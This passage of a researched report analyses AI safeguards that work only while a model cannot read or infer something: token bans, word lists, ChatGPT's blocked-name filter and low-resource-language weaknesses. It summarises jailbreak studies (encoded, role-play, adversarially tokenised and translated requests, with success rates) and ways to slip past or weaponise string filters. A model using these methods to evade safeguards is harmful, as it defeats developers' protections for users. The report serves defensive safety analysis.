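# Safeguards that depend on a model's ignorance, and what happens to them as models become more capable

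## What is a safeguard that depends on a model's ignorance?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run chat services on these models and increasingly let the models operate other software for users. A model that can explain how a vaccine works may also be able to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, leaking private facts or taking harmful actions.

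Some of these safeguards work only while the model cannot read, recall or infer something. These are *ignorance-dependent safeguards*. For example, a model may give a useless reply to a harmful request in a rare language because it reads that language badly. It may answer a question about a toxic chemical with nonsense because the developer has tried to erase the relevant facts. Models have gained abilities quickly, and any gain could remove the limitation that such a safeguard relies on. Safeguards may differ a good deal in whether this happens in practice, and in whether another protection takes over when it does.

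### How developers build and guard a language model

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into *tokens* rather than letters or whole words. Tokens are often parts of words, so "unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful". The model then computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds of times for a long answer.

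A model learns to predict well through training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the stages. During *pretraining*, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody decides in detail what the model learns from them. Text from across the internet includes recipes, proofs, program code, puzzles and many languages, and a model that has to predict all of this gains some command of each.

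A pretrained model will often continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further, partly through *refusal training*, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Typically, people or other models rate its replies, and the training rewards the ones they prefer. Developers also attack their own models and train them on the attacks that worked. This later training uses far less data than pretraining and mainly covers the kinds of request that someone thought to include.

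The product people use includes more than the model. Filters may screen what a user types and what the model writes. A separate model or classifier that does this screening is called a *guard model*. If the product can act in the world, for example by running code or sending email, the developer also decides which permissions to grant. Bengio and colleagues describe sandboxing, which restricts how a model can affect anything outside a closed environment. They find that all these measures have known weaknesses, which is the usual argument for using several together.

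### Three classes of safeguard and a test to tell them apart

Some safeguards work only while whoever they restrict lacks a particular piece of knowledge or skill. For example, parents who want to discuss dessert in front of a toddler spell the word out. This works until the child learns to spell, and then it fails even though no one has attacked it. A list of banned words that screens requests to a chat model can be the same kind of safeguard. It stops requests that contain a banned word but lets through the same requests in other words, so it protects only if the model cannot understand the rewording.

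A different kind of safeguard, an *understanding-dependent safeguard*, works because the model, or another model watching it, understands what a user is asking and why it is harmful. Similarly, a pharmacist can refuse to fill a prescription for two drugs that would be dangerous together because she knows more about them than the customer does. Refusal training and guard models that read a conversation for its meaning both aim to provide this kind of safeguard.

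A *hard limit* is a restriction enforced outside the model, so it holds regardless of what the model understands. A cash machine's daily withdrawal limit similarly applies to every customer, however much they know about banking. An office assistant program without credentials for the company's bank account cannot move money, whatever its instructions say and however capable the model is.

A safeguard depends on a model's ignorance if it would fail once the model understood everything, meaning that the model could read every language and cipher, recall every published fact and draw every inference that the evidence allowed. The toddler's parents' safeguard would fail under those conditions, while the cash machine's would still hold and the pharmacist's would work better than before. To tell the other two classes apart, we can suppose instead that the model understood nothing. It would still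 lack the bank credentials, but it would never make a refusal that depends on recognising harm.

In this report, a model "understands" a request if it can give a relevant and correct reply, whether or not there is any comprehension behind it.

The test applies to how a safeguard actually works, which may not match its label. A sandbox with a flaw the model has not found looks like a hard limit, but a model that understood everything would escape, so part of the protection depends on the model's ignorance. The same is true of a password stored in a file the model can open. Two filters may both appear as "content filter" on a diagram, though one matches strings of letters and the other judges meaning.

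### The model's ignorance and the attacker's

Safeguards that depend on a model's ignorance are easy to confuse with *security through obscurity*, a long-debated practice in computer security. It protects a system by hiding how it works, so it depends on the attacker's ignorance. The classic objection dates from 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second is that the system "must not require secrecy" and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble (translated in Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). All the security should lie in the key, which the users can change. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas argues more generally that any secret is a place where a system may break, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

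In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the security debate about obscurity to AI. They grant that a well-built system is harder to attack when the attacker does not know how it works. But they object to obscurity as the main protection, because it creates false confidence and because secrecy keeps away the people who would have found and reported the flaws.

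Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, have since proved part of this folklore. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine, and a closed system costs more to examine than an open one. Malicious hackers tend to expect a larger reward from a flaw than well-meaning hackers do, since selling or exploiting a flaw usually pays better than reporting it. They are therefore more willing to bear the extra cost, so malicious hackers make up a larger share of those who examine the closed system. Given enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaw found first by someone who will exploit it. The proof requires at least some well-meaning hackers who can examine open systems at no cost, and it does not automatically extend to cases where every hacker bears some cost.

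Little of this transfers directly to a model's ignorance. A model does not choose targets by expected reward, and publishing a safeguard's design does not by itself teach a model to read a rare language. Attackers learn through effort, leaks and each other, whereas a model's successor learns because its developer trains it to be better, so the developer's ordinary work weakens the safeguard. Petitcolas's advice about replaceable secrets is also hard to follow, because a user can change a stolen key within minutes but a developer has no comparable way to make a strong model bad at a language again.

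Some protections depend on both the attacker's ignorance and the model's. A poorly supported language, for example, is an obstacle only if the attacker has not thought of using it or the model cannot read it. Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy knew everything about the system, and then to ask what still protected them. The same method can test for safeguards that depend on a model's ignorance, by assuming that the model has full understanding and asking what protection remains.

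### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known account of how a model's abilities can extend beyond what its refusals cover. It proposes two causes of *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

Some attacks exploit conflicts between a model's objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can make these aims conflict, for instance by adding instructions to a harmful request that rule out a refusal. The model understands the request in this case, so the safeguard that fails did not depend on its ignorance.

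The other is *mismatched generalization*, in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its refusal training did not cover. Pretraining uses far more data, and far more varied data, than refusal training does. A model may therefore learn to read an unusual form of text, and follow instructions written in it, even though refusal training never included that form. If a harmful request is written that way, the model may answer it. Before the model could read the form, it would have given a confused reply to the same request, and a developer running safety tests would have seen nothing wrong. A safeguard that depends on the model's ignorance works only during that earlier stage.

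Wei and colleagues tested the idea on three leading models of early 2023 (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3). They took 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' own safety testing and applied 30 methods to them, including a control that left the request unchanged. They then labelled each reply by hand as an on-topic harmful answer, a refusal, or unclear. The unclear label covered replies in which the model had missed the point or had not understood.

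GPT-4 refused 94% of the requests in plain English. When the exchange was in an encoding that computers use to send data as text, it refused 66% and answered 34%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear. The weaker model was safer on this test because it could not understand the requests.

The stronger model did better elsewhere in the same data. The most effective role-play attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked on 97% of the requests, and on GPT-4 it worked on 75%. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. Greater capability made the model more vulnerable to some attacks and less vulnerable to others, so *Jailbroken* doesn't show that capability makes models less safe across the board.

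Training a model against particular attacks can leave it vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3 refused every request made through a role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods got a harmful answer.

Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix mismatched generalization. Larger models acquire more abilities, each of which adds ways to phrase a request, and refusals are not guaranteed to extend to them. They called for *safety-capability parity*, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Parity requires refusal training to cover every form of input the model can use. It also requires filters to read whatever the model can read, because they cannot flag a message they cannot decode.

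This explanation was an inference, because the companies had not published their training data, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. But later work has mostly found the same pattern in new places. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, by Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, finds that safety can fail to carry over between inputs that mean the same thing, including requests spread over several turns or images. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of many models, likens current safety training to overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely, because refusals rise on the scenarios that developers target but fail to generalise beyond them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same diagnosis and tests whether attacks that a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

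*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that current frontier models that refuse a harmful request in conversation do not always refuse it when they control a robot. The study is small, uses one wording per task, and relies on a language model to judge its simulated trials. The requests involve no cipher or rare language, so the model can read them in both settings, but its refusal does not always carry over to the robot.

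However, Bengio and colleagues list several older jailbreaks and note that many leading models now resist most of them, although new ones keep appearing. Refusal training can evidently teach models to handle a given form of input, but it is harder to establish how much harm occurs before it does.

### A simple formula for harmful answers

A little arithmetic helps to keep ability and refusal apart. Take one kind of harmful request, in one form. Let *c* be the chance that the model understands the request and can answer it, and let *r* be the chance that it refuses once it understands. The share of requests that get a harmful answer is then

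h = c(1 − r)

The model has to be able to answer and fail to refuse. The table uses three imaginary models to show what can happen as capability grows. Its numbers are made up for illustration.

| Model | c (can answer) | r (refuses once it understands) | h = c(1 − r) | h if c were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

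The small model almost never gives a harmful answer, because it can hardly follow the request. The middle model can follow most requests and refuses few, so more than half get a harmful answer. The strong model can follow nearly all requests but refuses nearly all of them, so it gives harmful answers about as rarely as the small model.

A tester who measured only h would rate the small and strong models about equally safe. The last column shows the result of setting c to 1, which applies the earlier test numerically by giving the model full ability on this kind of request and leaving its refusals unchanged. The small model's harmful share rises from under 5% to 90%, while the strong model's barely changes. An attacker who finds a wording that the small model can read removes most of its protection.

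When does h fall as models improve? Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln h = ln c + ln(1 − r), and for small changes this gives

Δh/h ≈ Δc/c − Δr/(1 − r)

The first term on the right is the proportional growth in ability. The second is the proportional shrinkage of 1 − r, the chance that the model goes ahead even though it understands. So h falls only when 1 − r shrinks proportionally faster than c grows. For a large jump from an old model to a new one, h falls exactly when (1 − r_new)/(1 − r_old) < c_old/c_new.

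Between the small model and the middle one, c grows sixteenfold. To keep h steady, the middle model would have had to refuse about 94% of the requests it understood, but it refuses 30%. Between the middle model and the strong one, c grows by less than a quarter, so a refusal rate of about 43% would have kept h steady, and the strong model refuses far more than that. Because c is a probability, it cannot exceed 1. Once a model can handle nearly every request of some kind, further gains in ability add almost nothing to h, and practically any improvement in refusal lowers it. The danger is greatest while c is rising steeply. That period may be long over for plain English and may not yet have begun for some obscure form of input, so a single value of h for a whole model would hide the differences between forms of input.

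The encoding test in *Jailbroken* roughly fits the formula if we estimate c as the share of replies not labelled unclear. This gives a c of 0.09 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 for GPT-4. Both models refused about two thirds of the requests they apparently understood, so on these figures the rise in harmful answers from 3% to 34% came almost entirely from the increase in c. The comparison is uncertain because GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate is based on only three of its 32 replies, and because a model may refuse an odd-looking input without understanding it.

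Other researchers have arrived at similar formulas. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, score a reply as zero if the model refused, and otherwise by how specific and convincing it is, because a useful harmful answer requires both willingness and capability. They included capability because many replies that were not refusals were useless. On 1,361 replies that people had rated for harmfulness, a method that only searched for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own scoring was off by about 0.01 on average. They also found that jailbreaks tend to lower the quality of a model's answers, so c depends on the form of a request as well as on the model.

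*Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits the same quantity into three factors for models that accept images: the chance that enough of the harmful intent survives, the chance that the model does not refuse if it survives, and the chance that the resulting answer is harmful and on target. The first and third factors together correspond to c. Like h = c(1 − r), the split follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not assume that the factors are independent. In the experiments, harmful answers rose and then fell as the input was distorted more strongly, because refusals weakened before comprehension did. This is the kind of hump the table describes, but the experiments varied the input and held the model fixed, so they cannot show what happens as models become more capable.

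There is evidence against counting on r to rise by itself as c does. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) examined how often openly downloadable models gave harmful guidance after correctly identifying the harm. They did so in 4% of cases for human trafficking and 79% for surveillance, so r can differ widely between subjects even when models understand both. An understanding-dependent safeguard therefore needs both the understanding and training that ties it to a refusal.

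The formula can't be used to predict anything until someone measures how c and r change. The idea that harmful answers first rise and then fall as models improve is a hypothesis, which has to be tested separately for each safeguard and could be wrong in several ways. Refusals might never increase enough to bring h back down; if r stayed at 0.30, h would level off at 0.70. Refusals might also increase early enough to prevent the initial rise. Or c might stay low even in very capable models, because they can neither find nor work out the missing information, and a safeguard that depends on their ignorance would then keep working.

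## Do banned words, banned tokens and name filters hold?

The simplest safeguards on a language model look for particular strings of characters and ignore their meaning. A *word list* is software outside the model that blocks any message containing a listed word, either before the model receives the message or after the model has replied. A *token ban* acts while the model is writing, and sets a token's score so low that the software never picks it. A *hard-coded name filter* is a very short word list that a developer writes into the product's code, usually to keep a few people's names out of replies.

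These filters take little effort to build and work quickly. But developers usually block a string because they want to keep out a subject or protect a person, not because they care about the string itself.

### Why banning a token does not ban the word

At each step of writing, a model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

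A token ban adds a large negative number to the banned token's score. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) used −100 in *Antislop*, where they tested token bans as a way to remove stock phrases from model-written fiction. That multiplies the token's weight by exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the token practically never appears. The other tokens' probabilities scale up in proportion. If the banned token had a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up had 0.2, the runner-up now has 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The ban changes nothing inside the model, and the runner-up is often another way to say the same thing.

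Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) might split into "cat" and "atonic". A developer who tries to block the word by banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Banning "atonic" instead would block any other word that contains it, perhaps "diatonic". The model generates one token at a time, so the rest of the word isn't yet determined when it reaches "cat".

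The same ban also blocks too little. "Catatonic" has nine letters, and each of the eight gaps between them can be cut or left alone, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to split the word. A string of *n* letters has 2ⁿ⁻¹. Only splits whose pieces are all in the vocabulary are usable, but there can still be many of them. A tokenizer always produces the same one, called the *canonical* split, while a model writing the word can in principle produce any of them.

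To block the word "catatonic" completely, a developer would have to ban at least one token in every sequence of tokens that spells it. One such sequence is the single letters, because vocabularies are usually built up from single characters. The ban would therefore have to include the token for c, a, t, o, n or i, plus at least one token from every sequence that doesn't use that letter's token. Even then, the model could still write "Catatonic" with a capital letter, "motionless" or "in a stupor".

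Models seldom spell out a banned word letter by letter unless something pushes them to. More often, they write a close variant of it. Paech and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark of word bans in machine translation, by Jon and colleagues, in which models got around the bans with small spelling changes and closely related word forms.

Long ban lists also damage the writing. Paech and colleagues tried them on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that anyone can download, and had another model grade the results. The writing scored 68 out of 100 with no ban. With 8,000 banned patterns, it scored 28 and was repetitive, misspelled and often incoherent. They considered token bans unusable at 2,000 patterns.

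They did much better with software that waits for the whole phrase. It scans the text after each new token. When a banned phrase is complete, it goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10⁻¹⁰ˢ, where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1, and picks again. At full strength this removed every banned phrase, even with a list of 8,000, and the writing scored no worse than before. But generation speed fell by 69% with 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000.

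A lower strength lets a banned word through when the context strongly favors it. In one worked example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the list. With *s* at 0.2, the word's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "mural", has only 0.0005, so "tapestry" stays. The software still matches strings, but whether a match is blocked now also depends on the model's probabilities for the word and its alternatives.

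Banning an exact phrase can work very well when the substitutes are acceptable, as they are here. An editor who bans "tapestry" from a model's fiction is happy to get "mural", but a developer who bans a word to keep out a dangerous subject has to block its synonyms too. Paech and colleagues left testing their method on toxic text to later work.

### Models can read words in unfamiliar pieces

A developer could hide a word from a model by breaking up the word's usual tokens if the model recognised the word only by those tokens. That might seem likely, since a model receives tokens rather than letters.

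In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three small downloadable models on 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and reading. They split the text either at random or into single characters, and the models had not been trained on either kind of split. Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of the three, kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters.

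The three models ranked in the same order for accuracy on normal text and for robustness to odd splits, so Zheng and colleagues suggested that stronger models are generally more robust. But three models from three developers are weak evidence for a trend, and a larger comparison complicates it. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the test in 27 languages with six tasks in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*.

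| Test | Model | Average score on normal text | Share kept, random splits | Share kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 20 benchmarks | Qwen 2.5 7B | 76 | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| English, 20 benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| English, 20 benchmarks | OLMo 2 7B | 68 | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| 27 languages, 6 tasks | Gemma 3 12B | 74 | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 27 languages, 6 tasks | Qwen 3 8B | 65 | 88.6% | 83.9% |
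| 27 languages, 6 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 76.2% | 59.0% |

In the multilingual test, Llama and Qwen did about equally well on normal text, but Llama lost twice as much accuracy as Qwen when the text was split at random. Gemma was clearly the most accurate of the three, but it lost more than Qwen when the text was split into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that robustness to such splits is a distinct property, not simply a by-product of a stronger model. Models also lost more in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many small pieces, while English held up comparatively well.

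This weakens the claim that a more capable model will always read broken-up text better. Developers still can't count on broken-up text as a barrier, because the model keeps well over half its performance even in the worst result in the table. Ghosh and Jyothi also found that a little extra training on varied splits reduced this weakness, and that training on English alone helped in other languages.

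No one had to set out to teach models this skill. Zheng and colleagues compared models at successive stages of training. Models fresh from pretraining produced garbled but sometimes relevant text when the input came in single characters. When someone who liked having guests asked for a recipe, one model replied, with most words misspelled, that it was glad to hear about the guests. Zheng and colleagues think such a model processes the meaning correctly but treats the odd splits as spelling mistakes and imitates them. Training on example instructions and replies removed the problem, apparently because it teaches a model to answer fluently however the question is written. A developer who had relied on the garbled replies for protection would have lost that protection through routine training to make the model useful.

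The unusual splits improved performance on some tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at identifying what a piece of code did was 83% when it received single characters, against 69% with normal tokens. Its accuracy on ten-digit arithmetic rose from 37% to 70% when the digits came in groups of three counted from the right, as people write them.

Refusals seem to carry over to unusual tokenizations less well than comprehension does. According to Ghosh and Jyothi, *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh et al., 2025) showed that splitting a harmful request into tokens in specially chosen ways can get it past a model's safety training. This is a very pure case of mismatched generalization, since the text stays the same and only the token boundaries change.

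The attack is mainly a danger when people run a downloaded model, because they can choose how to split the text. A user of a chat service normally just types, and the company's tokenizer makes the canonical split. Geh and colleagues demonstrated the attack only in English. Developers may be able to make the attack less effective, since Ghosh and Jyothi cite later work by Steger and colleagues (2026) in which training on randomly varied splits made models more robust to both random and adversarial splits.

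### The names that stopped ChatGPT

The best-documented name filter is ChatGPT's, which users discovered by accident in late November 2024 when the name "David Mayer" ended their chats with the message "I'm unable to produce a response". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and Jonathan Turley of George Washington University. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more people: the Australian mayor Brian Hood, the television anchor David Faber and the Italian regulator Guido Scorza.

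Hood's name was probably the first to be blocked. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had listed Hood among those found guilty in a bribery case. According to Hood's lawyers, he had alerted the authorities to the bribes and never faced charges. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's reporters ran into the block on his name a few months later.

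Turley had a similar grievance, because ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Turley (2024) writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that for more than a year afterwards, anyone who researched his name with ChatGPT got an error. But he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation to Zittrain, whose essay on the affair appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025), the yearly review of the Harvard centre he co-founded. The company told him that ChatGPT treated a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept making up facts about the person. It said the filter was a patch from early 2023 that it had left largely unmodified and planned to replace with something more refined. Zittrain had never complained,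 but OpenAI had apparently spot-checked a few professors' names in 2023 and added his after seeing what the model made up.

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* describes the blocks as a cheap way to avoid nuisance legal threats. That explanation fits Hood but fits Zittrain poorly, because he had made no threat. A company that wanted to stop its model from making things up about people, but had no reliable way to do so, would have had enough reason to block both names.

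Several details point to a filter outside the model. Zittrain describes replies that broke off mid-sentence or even mid-word, as though the model had selected the name and something else had then cut it off. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface had no trouble with the same names. ChatGPT could also discuss Zittrain normally if the reply included his middle initial.

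404 Media also found that roundabout requests for "David Mayer", including one that gave the name backwards, still produced the error. A filter that searched only the user's message for the name would have missed the reversed version. The model probably worked out what the user wanted and began to write the name, which allowed the output filter to catch it.

### Namesakes and broken sessions

A name filter applies to everyone who shares the name. Ars Technica noted that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and that a teacher with a student by that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it had lifted the block by 3 December. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found the other five blocks still in place.

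One David Mayer had already been harmed by this kind of matching. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) describes a theatre professor in Manchester whose name a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used as an alias. Until he died in 2023, aged 94, the professor had trouble with travel, bank transactions and academic correspondence. OpenAI would not say whether this was connected to the ChatGPT block. The comparison holds either way, because the watch list caused the same harm without a language model.

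The filter also suppressed true statements about the people it covered. When Zittrain asked ChatGPT who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, it named two of his colleagues and left him out. The chat stopped when he pressed it for more.

Strangers could also turn the filter against other users. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that a blocked name in barely legible type inside an image would end the session of anyone who gave ChatGPT that image, and the user might not know why. Ars Technica added that a website owner could probably stop ChatGPT from processing a page by putting a blocked name in its text. Goodside's trick works only because the model can read the faint type, so as models get better at reading images and web pages, such filters give outsiders more places to hide a trigger.

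It is unclear whether OpenAI still runs the filter in 2026. The latest dated test appears to be from April 2025, when the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked ChatGPT about Turley several times and got the old error message. Restrictions that involve names do continue in some form. *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (Moon, 2026) reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was declining to imitate well-known writers, living and dead. But this is different from being unable to print an author's name, and the refusals could come from training or hidden instructions just as well as from a list.

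### Which failures come from the model's understanding?

Most of the failures in the ChatGPT case would have happened with any model. A filter that looks for the exact string "Jonathan Zittrain" misses the name when it includes a middle initial, and blocks everyone else who has the same name. Getting around a banned word with an ordinary synonym doesn't require a more capable model either, since even the models of 2023 handled synonyms easily.

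The formula h = c(1 − r) helps to separate these failures from the ones that depend on the model. Suppose a word list stops a share *b* of the harmful answers that would otherwise get through. The remaining share is

h = c(1 − r)(1 − b)

*b* may be close to 1 for wordings that contain a listed word, but it is 0 for wordings that avoid the list. In that case, the outcome depends only on whether the model can follow the wording (*c*) and whether it refuses once it does (*r*).

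With a plain synonym, *c* was already near 1 for early chat models, so the list never gave much protection against a user who thought of one. With a badly altered spelling or an odd way of referring to something, *c* may be low for a weak model and high for a strong one. An unchanged list therefore gets worse over time, because each new model can understand more of the wordings that the list misses. (Altered spelling can mislead guard models as well, so replacing the list with a small classifier does not automatically solve this.)

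Filters on a model's replies have the same weakness. Zittrain mentions that ChatGPT ran normally when someone had it replace his name with an unrelated word. The model has to keep up the substitution throughout its reply, and a weaker one would presumably slip and trigger the filter. A name filter also cannot stop a capable model from working out who an unnamed person is.

Whether a string filter relies on the model's ignorance therefore depends on what the developer wants it to protect. A filter on a product's output can guarantee that the product never displays one exact string, no matter how much the model understands. But if the developer wants to keep a person or a subject out of the conversation, the filter works only until the user or the model finds another way to refer to it.

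### What exact matching is still good for

Zittrain's essay for the Berkman Klein Center makes a fair case for crude filters. Small changes in a prompt can produce very different replies, so nobody can be sure what a model will write, and only a crude filter is certain to remove a particular word. That certainty matters when a company has to stop an output quickly, as OpenAI did when Hood gave it 28 days to act.

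This kind of filter is also adequate when users aren't trying to get around it. Someone who casually asks about Brian Hood will probably type his name normally, and the filter will keep ChatGPT from repeating the bribery story under that name. It does little against a determined user, but that user already suspects the story is false or has some other reason to want it. The filter harms namesakes and people looking for accurate information, so a short list of distinctive names does less damage than a long list of common ones. Ending the whole chat was a separate choice, and a filter that withheld only the name or one sentence would have been much harder to use to disrupt other people's sessions.

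Exact matching suits strings whose exact form matters, such as a stock phrase or a password. For example, a company can use software to block any reply that contains one of its access keys. This would catch a key that the model copied into an answer by accident. It would miss a key that someone had persuaded a capable model to write in a disguised form, so the company would do better to keep its keys where the model cannot read them.

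## Does a model's weakness in a language act as a safeguard?

A list of banned English words doesn't stop a request in Swahili, but a model that reads Swahili badly may be unable to answer it. Many models are weak in Swahili because it is a *low-resource language*, one with little text in the training data.

Researchers usually classify a language as high- or low-resource by its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count a language as high-resource if its share is above 1% and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. A low-resource language can still be widely spoken. Bengali, for example, has about 285 million native speakers.

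In such a language, a model may at first give useless replies to harmful requests, later answer them, and finally refuse them. The formula h = c(1 − r) allows for all three stages.

### Models that cannot follow the request

Somali has 15 to 20 million native speakers and few digital resources. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small downloadable models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali. Each model had a standing instruction in English to be helpful, harmless and honest. A larger model sorted the replies into refusals, answers and unclear replies, with "unclear" covering those that were empty, off topic, incoherent or in the wrong language.

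| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Answered in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Refusals fell sharply in Somali, but for three of the models this mostly didn't lead to harmful answers. Aya answered 17 of the harmful requests in English and only 4 in Somali, so its weakness in Somali made it safer there.

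The weakness that provides this protection also makes the models less useful to Somali speakers. Dahir also tried 50 harmless Somali requests and judged 32% of Gemma's replies helpful, 2% of Aya's, 2% of Llama's, and none of Qwen's. A developer who wants to sell a product in Somalia will want to fix this, which would remove the protection.

Gemma's results give some idea of what might happen as other models get better at Somali. Across all four models, 30 Somali replies counted as answers. Nine of these were coherent passages of Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. But 60 of Gemma's 70 clear replies were refusals, compared with 7 of Llama's 19. If a later Llama could read Somali well and still refused at its current rate, it would answer about 63 of the 100 requests. Nineteen replies are too few for a reliable forecast, and the four models differ in much more than their Somali.

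### GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to show the middle stage clearly. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but it answered 79% in at least one of four low-resource languages. The rate for any single language was much lower than this combined figure, which later papers often repeat.

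| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The last column follows from the other three and gives a rough value for 1 − r. It shows that GPT-4 was at different stages in different languages. The model could follow most of the Zulu requests and refused few of them. In Hmong it gave an unclear reply two thirds of the time, often just naming the language or translating the request into English, but its clear replies were nearly always answers rather than refusals. A model with better Hmong and the same refusals would have been considerably more dangerous than GPT-4.

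Yong and colleagues call this a case of mismatched generalization. They could not say how GPT-4 had learned these languages, and they did not analyse why so many replies were unclear, though bad translations may explain some of them. Some protection remained even in Zulu, since the harmful answers tended to be less detailed than those GPT-4 gave to an English role-play attack.

Deng and colleagues considered ordinary users as well as attackers, because someone who asks a harmful question in Bengali may simply be a Bengali speaker. They built *MultiJail*, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. They used it to test GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models gave unsafe replies to fewer than 1% of the English prompts. The rate was 4.3% for ChatGPT and 3.6% for GPT-4 in high-resource languages, and 14.9% and 10.2% in low-resource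 languages.

These numbers are low compared with Yong's, although both teams tested the same version of GPT-4. The choice of languages seems to explain much of the difference. On Bengali, which both teams tested, the results were close, at 13.3% and 12.7%. Deng's other two low-resource languages were Swahili and Javanese. Neither team's results for its "low-resource" group are a good guide to the other's.

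The more capable model was safer in every group of languages in MultiJail. This is evidence that harm doesn't simply rise with ability, at least in languages the weaker model could already read.

Deng and colleagues also found an accidental safeguard. When they added a well-known English jailbreak instruction to the translated prompts, ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 81%. When they translated the instruction too, the rate dropped to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT did not fully understand the translated instruction.

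### Recognising harm without refusing

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Yoruba, it may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected the harm but not acted on it. Since the model's response doesn't show which happened, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tries to distinguish the two by examining the internals of three small models, versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama that Dahir also tested.

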